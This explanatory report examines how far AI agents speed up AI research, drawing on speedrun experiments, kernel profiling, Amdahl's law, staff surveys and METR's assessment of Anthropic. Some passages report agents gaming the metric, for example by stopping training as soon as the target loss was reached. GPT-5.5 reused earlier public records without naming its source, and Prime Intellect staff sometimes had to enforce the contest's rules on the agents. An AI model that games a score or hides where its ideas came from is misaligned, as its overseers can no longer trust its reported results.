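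After the runs, METR took at least 40 more timings of every program that appeared to make progress. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had not reduced the training time. Opus 4.8 had cut it by about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 by about 1 percent, which METR considers equal to one or two human contributions.

METR then asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes he would accept. Most of Opus 4.8's gain came from a change he liked, which gave a larger share of the training steps to the final stage, where the model sees longer stretches of text. The model then reached the target loss about 60 steps sooner. He rejected two other changes as too closely fitted to this particular target. One stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target, and the other, by GPT-5.5, froze part of the model once the loss was within 0.001 of it.

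The maintainer would have accepted about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, or gains of roughly 0.9 and 0.5 percent. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for training other models. Human contestants more often changed the architecture or the underlying system. But METR notes that big improvements have probably become harder for anyone to find, so the comparison with earlier human records is slightly unfair to the agents.

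METR's headline horizons count all of the re-timed gains, including the ones the maintainer rejected. They depend heavily on the assumed price of human work:

| Human cost of a 1 percent gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Cutting the assumed price of a 1 percent gain by a person from $2,500 to $1,000 shortens Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 27 and puts GPT-5.5 ahead. At $1,000, a person could match Opus 4.8's entire gain for $1,500, so the human line overtakes the agent's almost immediately. At $10,000, the lines cross only after the agents have stopped improving. Opus 4.8's horizon is then $14,400, which is what a person would charge for a 1.44 percent gain. That is more than METR let the agents spend, so the figure assumes that Opus 4.8 would have made no further gains with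 the extra money.

The agents' cost curves and percentage gains are therefore more reliable than the horizons, since a reader who disagrees with METR about the price of human work can draw a different line through the same curves. But only the horizon, not the percentage, shows whether a lab with a given sum should spend it on an agent or a person. Even at METR's middle price, the agents were worth using only for the first few thousand dollars of a contest that had taken about $250,000 of labor.

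A better agent could be at least as cost-effective as people at every budget. The two curves would then never cross, and the horizon could not be calculated. In that case, METR suggests reporting the agent's cost per 1 percent gain, as it does for people.

### Newer models on METR's speedrun

METR has since used a constrained version of the contest, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, to test Anthropic's models before release. METR (2026) ran it on Claude Mythos 5.1, which did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5, according to Anthropic's September system card. Later in September, METR (2026) used it as one of five tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based primarily on the model's strong speedrun performance and information from Anthropic.

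All of these models are newer than the ones in the July experiment, so a horizon of $3,300 is out of date as an estimate for the best agents of late 2026. The size of the change is harder to state because a score on a constrained task can't be placed on the July cost curves, where agents had 32 GPUs and up to $10,000. Estimating a new horizon would require repeating those long runs with the newer models. METR's wider tests of public models also indicate improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

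The July experiment also did not test people working with an agent, which is how most engineers would use one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot study of this case. METR randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a factor of 1.8.

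Everyone in the pilot worked with AI, so the 1.8 figure measures the advantage of one model over another, not the value of having an agent. It does show that a newer model can save a person hours on this kind of work, which a test of agents working alone would not show.

### Prime Intellect's optimizer records

The speedrun has a separate track for optimizers, where the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. Contestants can change the optimizer, its settings and schedules, and the model's initial parameters, but not the architecture or the data. Agents briefly held the record in May 2026. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the company Prime Intellect reports that it let two agents work on the track for two weeks. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, in 2,950, both fewer than the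 human record of 2,990.

The agents improved on the human record by 2 percent, using about 10,000 training runs and around 14,000 hours of H200 time. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the computing would have cost $28,000. Attributing all of that to the last 60 steps would overstate their cost, because the agents had started much further back. They had beaten several earlier records along the way, and people had overtaken them in between.

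Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent. After one restart, Claude checked the contest's public submissions again and found Contra-Muon, a human contestant's variant of Muon that became part of Claude's record. When the staff required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

Both agents were good at combining other people's methods and tuning the result. They rarely tried removing anything, although one unusually thorough round of removals cut Claude's record by about 20 steps. They also sometimes rejected a new optimizer without retuning its learning rate, much like the researchers who had compared their optimizers with an untuned AdamW.

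A program that sets a record by needing 2 percent fewer steps could still take longer to run, because some optimizers do more calculation per step and this track has no time limit.

### Eighteen models without the internet

By August, the human contestants had moved on again, to a claimed 2,600 steps. For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the company ran 18 models on the optimizer track, 153 runs in all, without internet access. It started them from ordinary tuned code at 3,290 steps, well behind the record. The results therefore show how much of the human progress a model could recover by itself. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best run of each model, including these five:

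| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days used | Share of human gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

The table includes the two strongest models from METR's July experiment, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had removed 280 steps, Opus 4.8 had removed 110 and GPT-5.5 had removed 56. These differences give a rough idea, from a related task, of how much the July results understate newer agents. With about 1,670 GPU-hours and no access to other contestants' work, Fable 5 finished far below the 2,930 steps of May but still 5 percent behind the best human claim.

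Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 comes largely from its longer run. At 24 hours the two models had recovered 41 and 36 percent of the human gain, a much smaller gap than the 82 and 54 percent they had reached by the end of their runs. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models and continued the most promising one. This is a sensible way to save computing, but it means that the table shows better results for those models than a typical run would.

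The choice of baseline affects the weakest models most. The contest had accepted the tuned code at 3,250 steps, but the code needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's stricter check, which requires the average loss over eight runs to be clearly below the target. Measuring from 3,250 instead of 3,290 hardly changes Fable 5's share, which becomes 81 percent, but lowers GPT-5.5's from 8 percent to 2.5 percent.

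Almost all the models found similar ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The better models ran better experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky run, or blamed it for a crash that their own bug had caused. Fable 5 and Opus 5 retried ideas that had failed earlier, since a change that does nothing in one version of the program may help in another. One such retry saved 31 steps for Fable 5, more than 1 percent of the total. In many runs, the models also discovered that the same program with the same random seed gives slightly different losses each time. This noise is smaller than the difference between seeds, so they could detect smaller gains without extra compute by comparing two programs on the same seed.

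### The fall to 6.7 seconds

METR chose the main speedrun partly because its progress was regular, with no cut of more than 8 percent between January 2025 and April 2026. Progress has since become less regular. One record, which combined a large table of word sequences with changes to the optimizer, the model and the number formats, cut the time from 67.56 seconds to 39.9. Then, on October 28, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a time of 6.7 seconds.

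The new record uses the computer's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, to build a table from the training data that lists which token most often follows each short sequence of tokens. The model receives these likely continuations as hints when it predicts text, and it learns how much weight to give them. A small model that trains for a few seconds retains almost nothing it has seen only once, and the table supplies the missing information. On passages from *Moby-Dick* and other texts that appear only a few times in the table's data, the hints reduce the loss from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2. Most of the total gain comes from more ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

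At METR's rate of $2,500 per 1 percent, cutting the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 should have cost about $440,000, which is more than METR's estimate for all the labor on the contest's first 82 records. The rate may still be a fair price for the small improvements available around record 78, which is all METR used it for. But it can't be used to predict the results of a larger budget when a single idea can be worth more than a hundred ordinary ones. METR had warned that its method works badly on problems where progress comes in jumps.

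The record also shows how much room for improvement remained at the agents' starting point. In March 2026, the best time from dozens of contestants was 85.56 seconds, but the program could still become almost 13 times faster on the same hardware. A 1.5 percent gain was therefore not one of the last few available, though it would naturally have seemed so at the time. The best known time reflects only what people have tried so far, and it can be much slower than the best possible time.

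Some of that headroom depends on the contest's rules, which fix the GPUs and the loss but allow a model to use a lookup table. Someone who wants a cheaper way to train a model that works without the table would gain much less. A large model trained for months also memorizes far more of its data, so hints from such a table would probably help it less.

### What 1 percent on a record is worth

Record 78 has a speedup of 31.6x over the original 45-minute program, and Opus 4.8's version of it has a speedup of 32.0x. The difference is small, but it is the only part of the speedup that people hadn't already found. An agent that sped up careless code by 50x might have used only textbook techniques. The 1.5 percent improvement on record 78 is therefore stronger evidence that AI can advance a field, provided that it is real and the agent didn't get it from somebody else.

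Differences in timing can easily hide gains this small. In early 2026, one contestant improved a record that officially stood at 86.10 seconds. On the contestant's machine, the old program took 86.74 seconds and the new one 86.22. Comparing the new time with the official record would have made a real improvement look like a slowdown. The contest's rules avoid this by subtracting the measured difference, 0.52 seconds, from the official time. In the history that Brunborg compiled, the official time of one unchanged program rose from 176 seconds to 180.8 when the contest changed its timing method and PyTorch version in 2025. That 2.7 percent increase is larger than Opus 4.8's whole gain.

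Public records can also end up in a model's training data. METR first started its agents from record 12, which takes about five minutes, but abandoned those results after finding that the models had knowledge of later records. Opus 4.7's output stated this openly. GPT-5.5's output never mentioned the later records, but its changes closely resembled records 18, 22 and 24. When METR started the agents from record 78 and asked about later records, none of the models showed any knowledge of them, including Opus 4.8, whose training data runs to May 2026. That is reassuring, though GPT-5.5's behavior shows that a model can use an idea without naming its source. Prime Intellect's ban on internet access doesn't solve this problem, because it only blocks lookups during the run.

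Developers may also train models on the speedrun. Its clear score and known record make it easy to reward a model automatically. In the conference talk *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) recommends speedruns for training as well as for testing. In July, METR noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had said publicly whether it trains on the speedrun. If they do, a rising speedrun score would overstate a model's progress as a researcher.

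Moving the starting point forward avoids known records, but the later program may already include other agents' work. By April 2026, four of the speedrun's records credited an AI agent along with a human. These records cut the training time by about 4 percent in total, and all four came before record 78. One of the agents, Station, found a setting that the compiled code had silently ignored for months. If agents are good at finding certain kinds of improvement, fewer of these will remain in a program that other agents have worked on, and the next agent will look weaker than it is. An older starting point leaves more of these improvements to find, but more of the answers have been published. Testing from both would show how much the choice matters.

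It is also unclear how much a gain on a 124-million-parameter model would help with a large one. Muon is the best evidence that speedrun gains can carry over, since developers have used it in much larger models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But Muon was a new optimizer, whereas the agents in METR's July experiment mostly adjusted settings that suit one small model and one target loss. The most direct test is to apply the same change to a model several times larger, tune both versions equally well, and measure how much of the 1 percent gain remains.

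## What a task speedup implies for AI development as a whole

An agent can make one piece of code many times faster and barely shorten the time a company needs to develop its next model. The effect depends mainly on how much of the development time that code originally took.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a training run takes 100 hours and one kernel accounts for 10 of them. Making that kernel twice as fast saves 5 hours. Making it 50 times as fast saves 9.8, and even an infinitely fast kernel would save only 10. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this kind of argument in 1967, and engineers call it Amdahl's law:

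share of total time saved = s × (1 − 1/σ)

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/σ)

Here s is the operation's share of the original running time and σ is the operation's own speedup. The table gives the overall speedup for several combinations:

| Share of total time | Operation 2x faster | Operation 52x faster | Operation takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03x | 1.05x | 1.05x |
| 50% | 1.33x | 1.96x | 2x |
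| 90% | 1.82x | 8.5x | 10x |

AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses Gemini models to write and test programs, found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into blocks. According to Google DeepMind's 2025 report, this made a kernel in Gemini's training code 23 percent faster than Google's own tuned version and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

We can check whether the two numbers are consistent by solving the formula for s. A kernel that is 1.23 times as fast saves 18.7 percent of its own time, so its share of the training time was 0.01 ÷ 0.187, or about 5.3 percent. If "23 percent faster" instead means 23 percent less time, the share is 4.3 percent. Rounding matters more than this ambiguity, since a training-time saving that rounds to 1 percent could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 percent, which would put the share between 2.7 and 8 percent. All of these shares are believable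 for a single kernel, so the numbers are consistent. They also imply that further work on this kernel could not have cut training time by much more than another 4 percent.

A 1 percent cut can still be worth having. On a training run that costs $500 million, it would save $5 million.

### How much of a model's time a new kernel can reach

Kernel benchmarks measure σ but not s. Agarwal and colleagues set out to measure s by profiling seven workloads, recording how long each GPU kernel takes while a model runs. They treated matrix multiplications, convolutions and attention (the step that relates each word to earlier ones) as already optimal when the model used an expert-written library for them, and simpler operations, such as normalizations, sums and table lookups, as addressable. The addressable fraction is the share of running time spent in operations that a new kernel could plausibly speed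 up.

| Workload | Already optimal | Addressable | Projected time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter language model, in use | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 2.4% |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, in use | 79.8% | 16.8% | 2.5% |
| Recommender, training | 32.5% | 41.9% | 6.2% |
| Image model, in use | 36.8% | 46.1% | – |
| Image model, training | 29.0% | 55.3% | – |
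| Recommender, in use | 37.4% | 58.2% | 8.6% |

The language models use the transformer architecture, as nearly all current chatbots do. They have the least addressable time because engineers have worked hardest on them. If every addressable operation took no time, the 70-billion-parameter model would run only 1.1 times as fast, while a recommender, which ranks products or advertisements for a user, would run 2.4 times as fast.

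The last column is a more realistic projection. Agarwal and colleagues multiplied the addressable fraction by the share of kernels GPT-5.6 could beat, and then by the time a typical winning kernel saves. For the recommender in use, that is 58.2% × 41.7% × 35.6%, or 8.6%. The second and third numbers come from 12 recommender kernels they wrote for this purpose. The model won on 5 of them, with a median speedup of 1.552x.

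The estimate for language models uses the same rates as the one for recommenders, which is too generous. On KernelBench's general operations, GPT-5.6 had confirmed speedups on 22 of 56 problems, with a median of 1.235x. With those rates instead, the projected savings on language models fall to between 0.7 and 1.3 percent. This is closer to the paper's summary, which puts the realistic gain on transformers at roughly 1 percent.

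The recommender projection is also uncertain, because five wins out of 12 are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 19 to 68 percent. In addition, the addressable time is concentrated in a few places, with a single kernel that looks up and adds table entries taking 37.4 percent of the total. The overall saving is about 16 percent if the model speeds up that kernel by the median amount and about 3 percent if it fails to. The projected 8.6 percent is an average of these two outcomes.

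All of these measurements come from A100 GPUs, with one batch size per workload, and the kernel tests cover only single operations. A newer chip with a different balance of arithmetic and memory speed would have a different profile. The assumption that library kernels are already optimal matters more than these limits. AlphaEvolve improved a matrix multiplication that experts had tuned, and the best agents of late 2026 can beat some expert kernels. If an agent made the matrix multiplications and attention in a language model 5 percent faster, and these took 80 percent of the time, the saving would be 3.8 percent, which is more than Agarwal and colleagues project from all the addressable operations together.

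Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed list of operations, which a redesign can change. The largest speedup on the recommender kernels, 6.9x, came from a kernel that does the work of eight separate lookups and writes the combined result directly. Similarly, an optimizer that reaches the same loss in 10 percent fewer steps saves about 10 percent of the training time, even if every kernel already runs at the hardware limit. In the 14-billion-parameter training run, updating the parameters took 18.2 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this step has to move 88 billion bytes, which takes about 59 milliseconds at the memory speed they could achieve, and they measured 56. A new kernel therefore can't shorten the step much, but a training method with fewer updates can reduce the total time spent on it. The biggest gains in the NanoGPT speedrun came from redesigns of this kind, so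 an agent with permission to change everything could exceed the limit that profiling sets on gains from new kernels.

### From computing time to research time

The same formula applies to people. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, 8 reviewing and discussing it, and 12 setting up experiments and interpreting them. If an agent makes the coding eight times faster, the same work takes 22.5 hours, a speedup of 1.8x. If the agent's code is also harder to check, and review grows from 8 hours to 12, the speedup falls to 1.5x. At Anthropic, human review became a new bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code.

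A task speedup also changes what work people do. When code is faster to write, they write more of it, and they may try experiments that used to be too much trouble. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the number of lines, not their value.

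Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. He used a standard economic model in which the two kinds of work can partly replace each other:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, β is 0.5. If they produce eight times as much code and do the same amount of other work, they get √8, or about 2.8, times as much research done. This is well above the 1.8x from Amdahl's law because researchers use the extra code to make up for a shortage of other work, for instance by testing five ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test.

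Kwa also argues against the strict version of the bottleneck, in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If that were true and researchers split their time sensibly, total code output could at most have doubled, but Anthropic's rose eightfold. So either the proportions are flexible or researchers are producing a lot of code that doesn't help.

Kwa takes seriously the possibility that AI writes more lines for the same function and that staff build tools that are nice to have but of little use. If AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code, his estimate falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x. If AI's code is also 1.83 times as long as a person's, the estimate falls to about 2x. His central guess is 2.5x from coding agents alone, though he notes that others at METR disagree. A commenter on his analysis objected that when code is easier to produce, a team can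 test more product ideas but doesn't find good ones any more often. If that is also true of AI research, most of the additional code has little value and even 2x may be too high.

### Asking the staff

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes work that nobody would have done by hand, a common source of inflated estimates. One example of such work is a batch of more than 800 bug fixes by Claude that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years.

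Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower than 4x, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. The tools were much weaker then, so the result can't be applied to current ones, but it shows that people can misjudge even the direction of the effect.

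Better data are hard to get. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's attempt to repeat the trial with newer tools. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who benefit most are probably the least willing to give it up, so a sample without them would understate how useful AI is. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made the time they spent on each task hard to measure.

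METR (2026) had earlier reviewed a different Anthropic staff survey, from the company's February risk report, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, distinguishes several things a reported 4x productivity gain could mean. The strongest is that Anthropic would be equally well off if it lost all its AI tools but every employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings. A weaker meaning is that the company would be equally well off if it instead had four times as many employees, which is worth much less because extra people have to coordinate. The weakest is that last week's work would have taken four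 times as long without AI, even if much of that work wasn't important.

Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that Mythos Preview made staff about 1.55 times faster in the demanding sense. It also criticized Anthropic for reporting a 4x figure in the model's system card with almost no information on how it had asked the question. Anthropic has since published the sample size and more of the wording, which addresses part of the criticism. But the poll still measures opinions, and half the respondents answered 4x or less.

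### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even if researchers really do work four times faster, AI won't improve four times faster, because progress also depends on computing power. Redwood estimates the effect in two steps. Progress in algorithms depends on both labor and the computing available for experiments:

algorithmic progress = labor speed^0.55 × compute^0.45

It then assumes that algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect, account for the rest. With experiment compute unchanged, the formula gives these results:

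| Researchers' speed | Algorithmic progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x (Redwood's guess) | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 2.5x (Kwa's guess) | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 4x (Anthropic's poll) | 2.1x | 1.8x |
| 5.3x | 2.5x | 2.0x |

The exponents are rough estimates. Redwood considers a labor exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with those values the last figure in the 4x row would be 1.3x or 2.1x.

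In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times what it observed. Redwood found this hard to believe because, with its exponent, the formula gives more than fivefold faster progress when researchers are 40x faster. For 40x to produce only a doubling, the labor exponent would have to be about 0.25, lower than any value Redwood finds plausible. A company that believed Anthropic's estimate would expect plenty of warning before the pace doubled, but on Redwood's numbers, a true 4x uplift would already nearly double it.

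### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) looks at the tasks that researchers give to agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human help finished 46 percent of tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users.

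The 25 percent success rate seems low, given that agents do very well on isolated kernels and that fast kernels matter most in serving code. A kernel benchmark provides a short program, a correctness check and a timer, but serving code has to work with many other systems, and an engineer may need to know things that aren't written in the task. The success rate is therefore a better guide than a kernel speedup to how much of an engineer's job an agent can do unaided.

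A success rate also doesn't translate directly into a speedup. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher redoes every failure from scratch. At a success rate of 23 percent, the average task takes 2.8 hours, a speedup of 1.07x. At 46 percent it takes 2.1 hours (1.4x), and at 79 percent 1.1 hours (2.7x). Agents became twice as likely to succeed between March and October, but under these assumptions nearly all the benefit came in the second half of the increase. The speedup would be larger if the researcher could reuse parts of a failed attempt, and smaller if they missed a subtle mistake.

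OpenAI warned in a September report that overall progress probably won't keep up with measured task speedups, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how quickly a company's models improve, rather than the inputs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing.

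METR's main measurement estimates that scores on Anthropic's capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and that October, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's pace of improvement has roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x.

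The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4x. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case 1.4x is a poor estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the Anthropic-only estimate was about 1.7x before METR included the company's recent internal models. From the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed.

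METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

If AI is responsible for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, it has raised the pace to about 1.7x. Under Redwood's formula, researchers would have to work 3.8 times faster to produce that, which is close to the 4x in Anthropic's poll. If the true acceleration is 1.4x, the same calculation gives 2x. The formula is too rough for the match with the poll to mean much, but both results are above Redwood's guess of 1.55x for an earlier model. Ryan Greenblatt, who devised the formula, had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to Mowshowitz.

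Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the redactions covered "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment about how much of the acceleration is due to AI and, to a lesser extent, about the acceleration itself.

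METR's conclusion differs less from Anthropic's own view than the headlines suggested. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but hadn't yet doubled its speed. It also lowered its confidence in that assessment because its task-based tests had begun to saturate, Benzinga (2026) reported. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that, in the private version of the report, the company put its central estimate just below 2x and considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

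### Why 52x and 1.9x don't conflict

Mythos Preview's 52x on the training-code test compares the running times of two programs, while METR's 1.9x compares the rates of improvement before and after October 2025. Neither figure can be converted into the other, and a model could score very high on the test without any change in the pace of progress. If speed on the test doubled every three months for two years while the capability index rose by 10 points each year, the task speedup would reach 256x, but the pace of progress would be the same in both years. The pace can also double while the score on a saturated test stays the same.

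Amdahl's law explains why the second number should be so much smaller. If optimizing small programs made up 10 percent of the work in developing a model, a 52x speedup in that work would make development only 1.11 times faster. To reach the 1.7x that METR's estimates attribute to AI, agents would have to cut total development time by about 42 percent, however fast they were at any one task. If the 1.9x is right, it is evidence that AI helps with far more than the kind of work the test covers.

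Even for this kind of work, the useful gain is smaller than 52x, because nobody at Anthropic would otherwise have shipped the slow starting code.

### The case that task speedups foretell broad automation

Speeding up a program involves rewriting it, timing it and trying again, and much of AI research follows a similar loop on a larger scale. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that progress in between consists mostly of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, a model that is much better than an expert at speeding up programs mainly needs more time, more computing power and a broader set of tools to do this kind of research.

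Agents are also taking over some of the work that was supposed to be a bottleneck. Review became a constraint at Anthropic, and Claude now reviews every proposed change to the company's code. In a retrospective test, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026, though another Claude judged the sessions. The 5x ceiling from Amdahl's law assumes a fixed division of labor, so it no longer applies if the agent learns to do the remaining 20 percent of the work.

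Anthropic also has some evidence on judgment. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked different models for the next step. A judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51 percent of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, five months later, 64 percent of the time. Choosing moments where the researcher had gone wrong favored the models. Where the researcher's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how models' judgment compares with researchers', but the increase is better evidence that models are improving, because the set of moments stayed the same.

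The best support comes from METR, because its data cover the whole process. Scores on optimization tasks rose steeply from late 2025, and the company's overall progress sped up over the same period. Lorica and Mowshowitz both report that METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. This suggests that the 2025 task results were relevant to real development.

### The case that they don't

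Optimization tasks are unusually easy to automate because the goal is fixed, the score arrives within minutes, and a wrong idea wastes almost no time or money. Much of the rest of AI research has none of these advantages. For example, testing a choice of architecture for the next large model may take months and a great deal of money, and there may be only one chance to get it right.

When quick, inexpensive work takes almost no time, slow work takes up almost all of a project's remaining time. Suppose coding and small experiments take 60 percent of a project's time, and large experiments and decisions take 40 percent. Speeding up the first group by 4x makes the project 1.8 times faster, but going from 4x to 52x makes it only another 1.3 times faster. In that case, most of the large rise in task speedups during 2026 would have come after the point where it could shorten the project much. Experiments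 also need GPUs, so an agent that proposes ten times as many experiments must still wait for the same machines.

Results from small tasks may not carry over to large ones. Claude agents beat two researchers on the problem of supervising a stronger model, but the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and the scoring. OpenAI's 25 percent figure for serving code suggests a similar gap between results on a clean task and results on an existing system.

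METR's evidence against this argument is limited because the capability index is built from benchmarks and METR restricts its conclusion to well-specified tasks. If models are improving fastest where answers are easy to check, both the task speedups and the index will rise quickly, and their agreement will be weak evidence about work that neither covers.

The objection weakens forecasts of complete automation more than predictions of faster progress. Even with 40 percent of the work untouched, development could become 2.5 times faster, which exceeds METR's central estimate. How much further it could go depends on whether that 40 percent is shrinking. To find out, a company could record the days from an idea to a confirmed result in a large model, and divide them among coding, waiting for computers, review and decisions. Total time would keep falling from one model to the next if agents were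 removing the bottlenecks, but if they were only speeding up the easy parts, coding time would shrink toward zero while the rest stayed the same.
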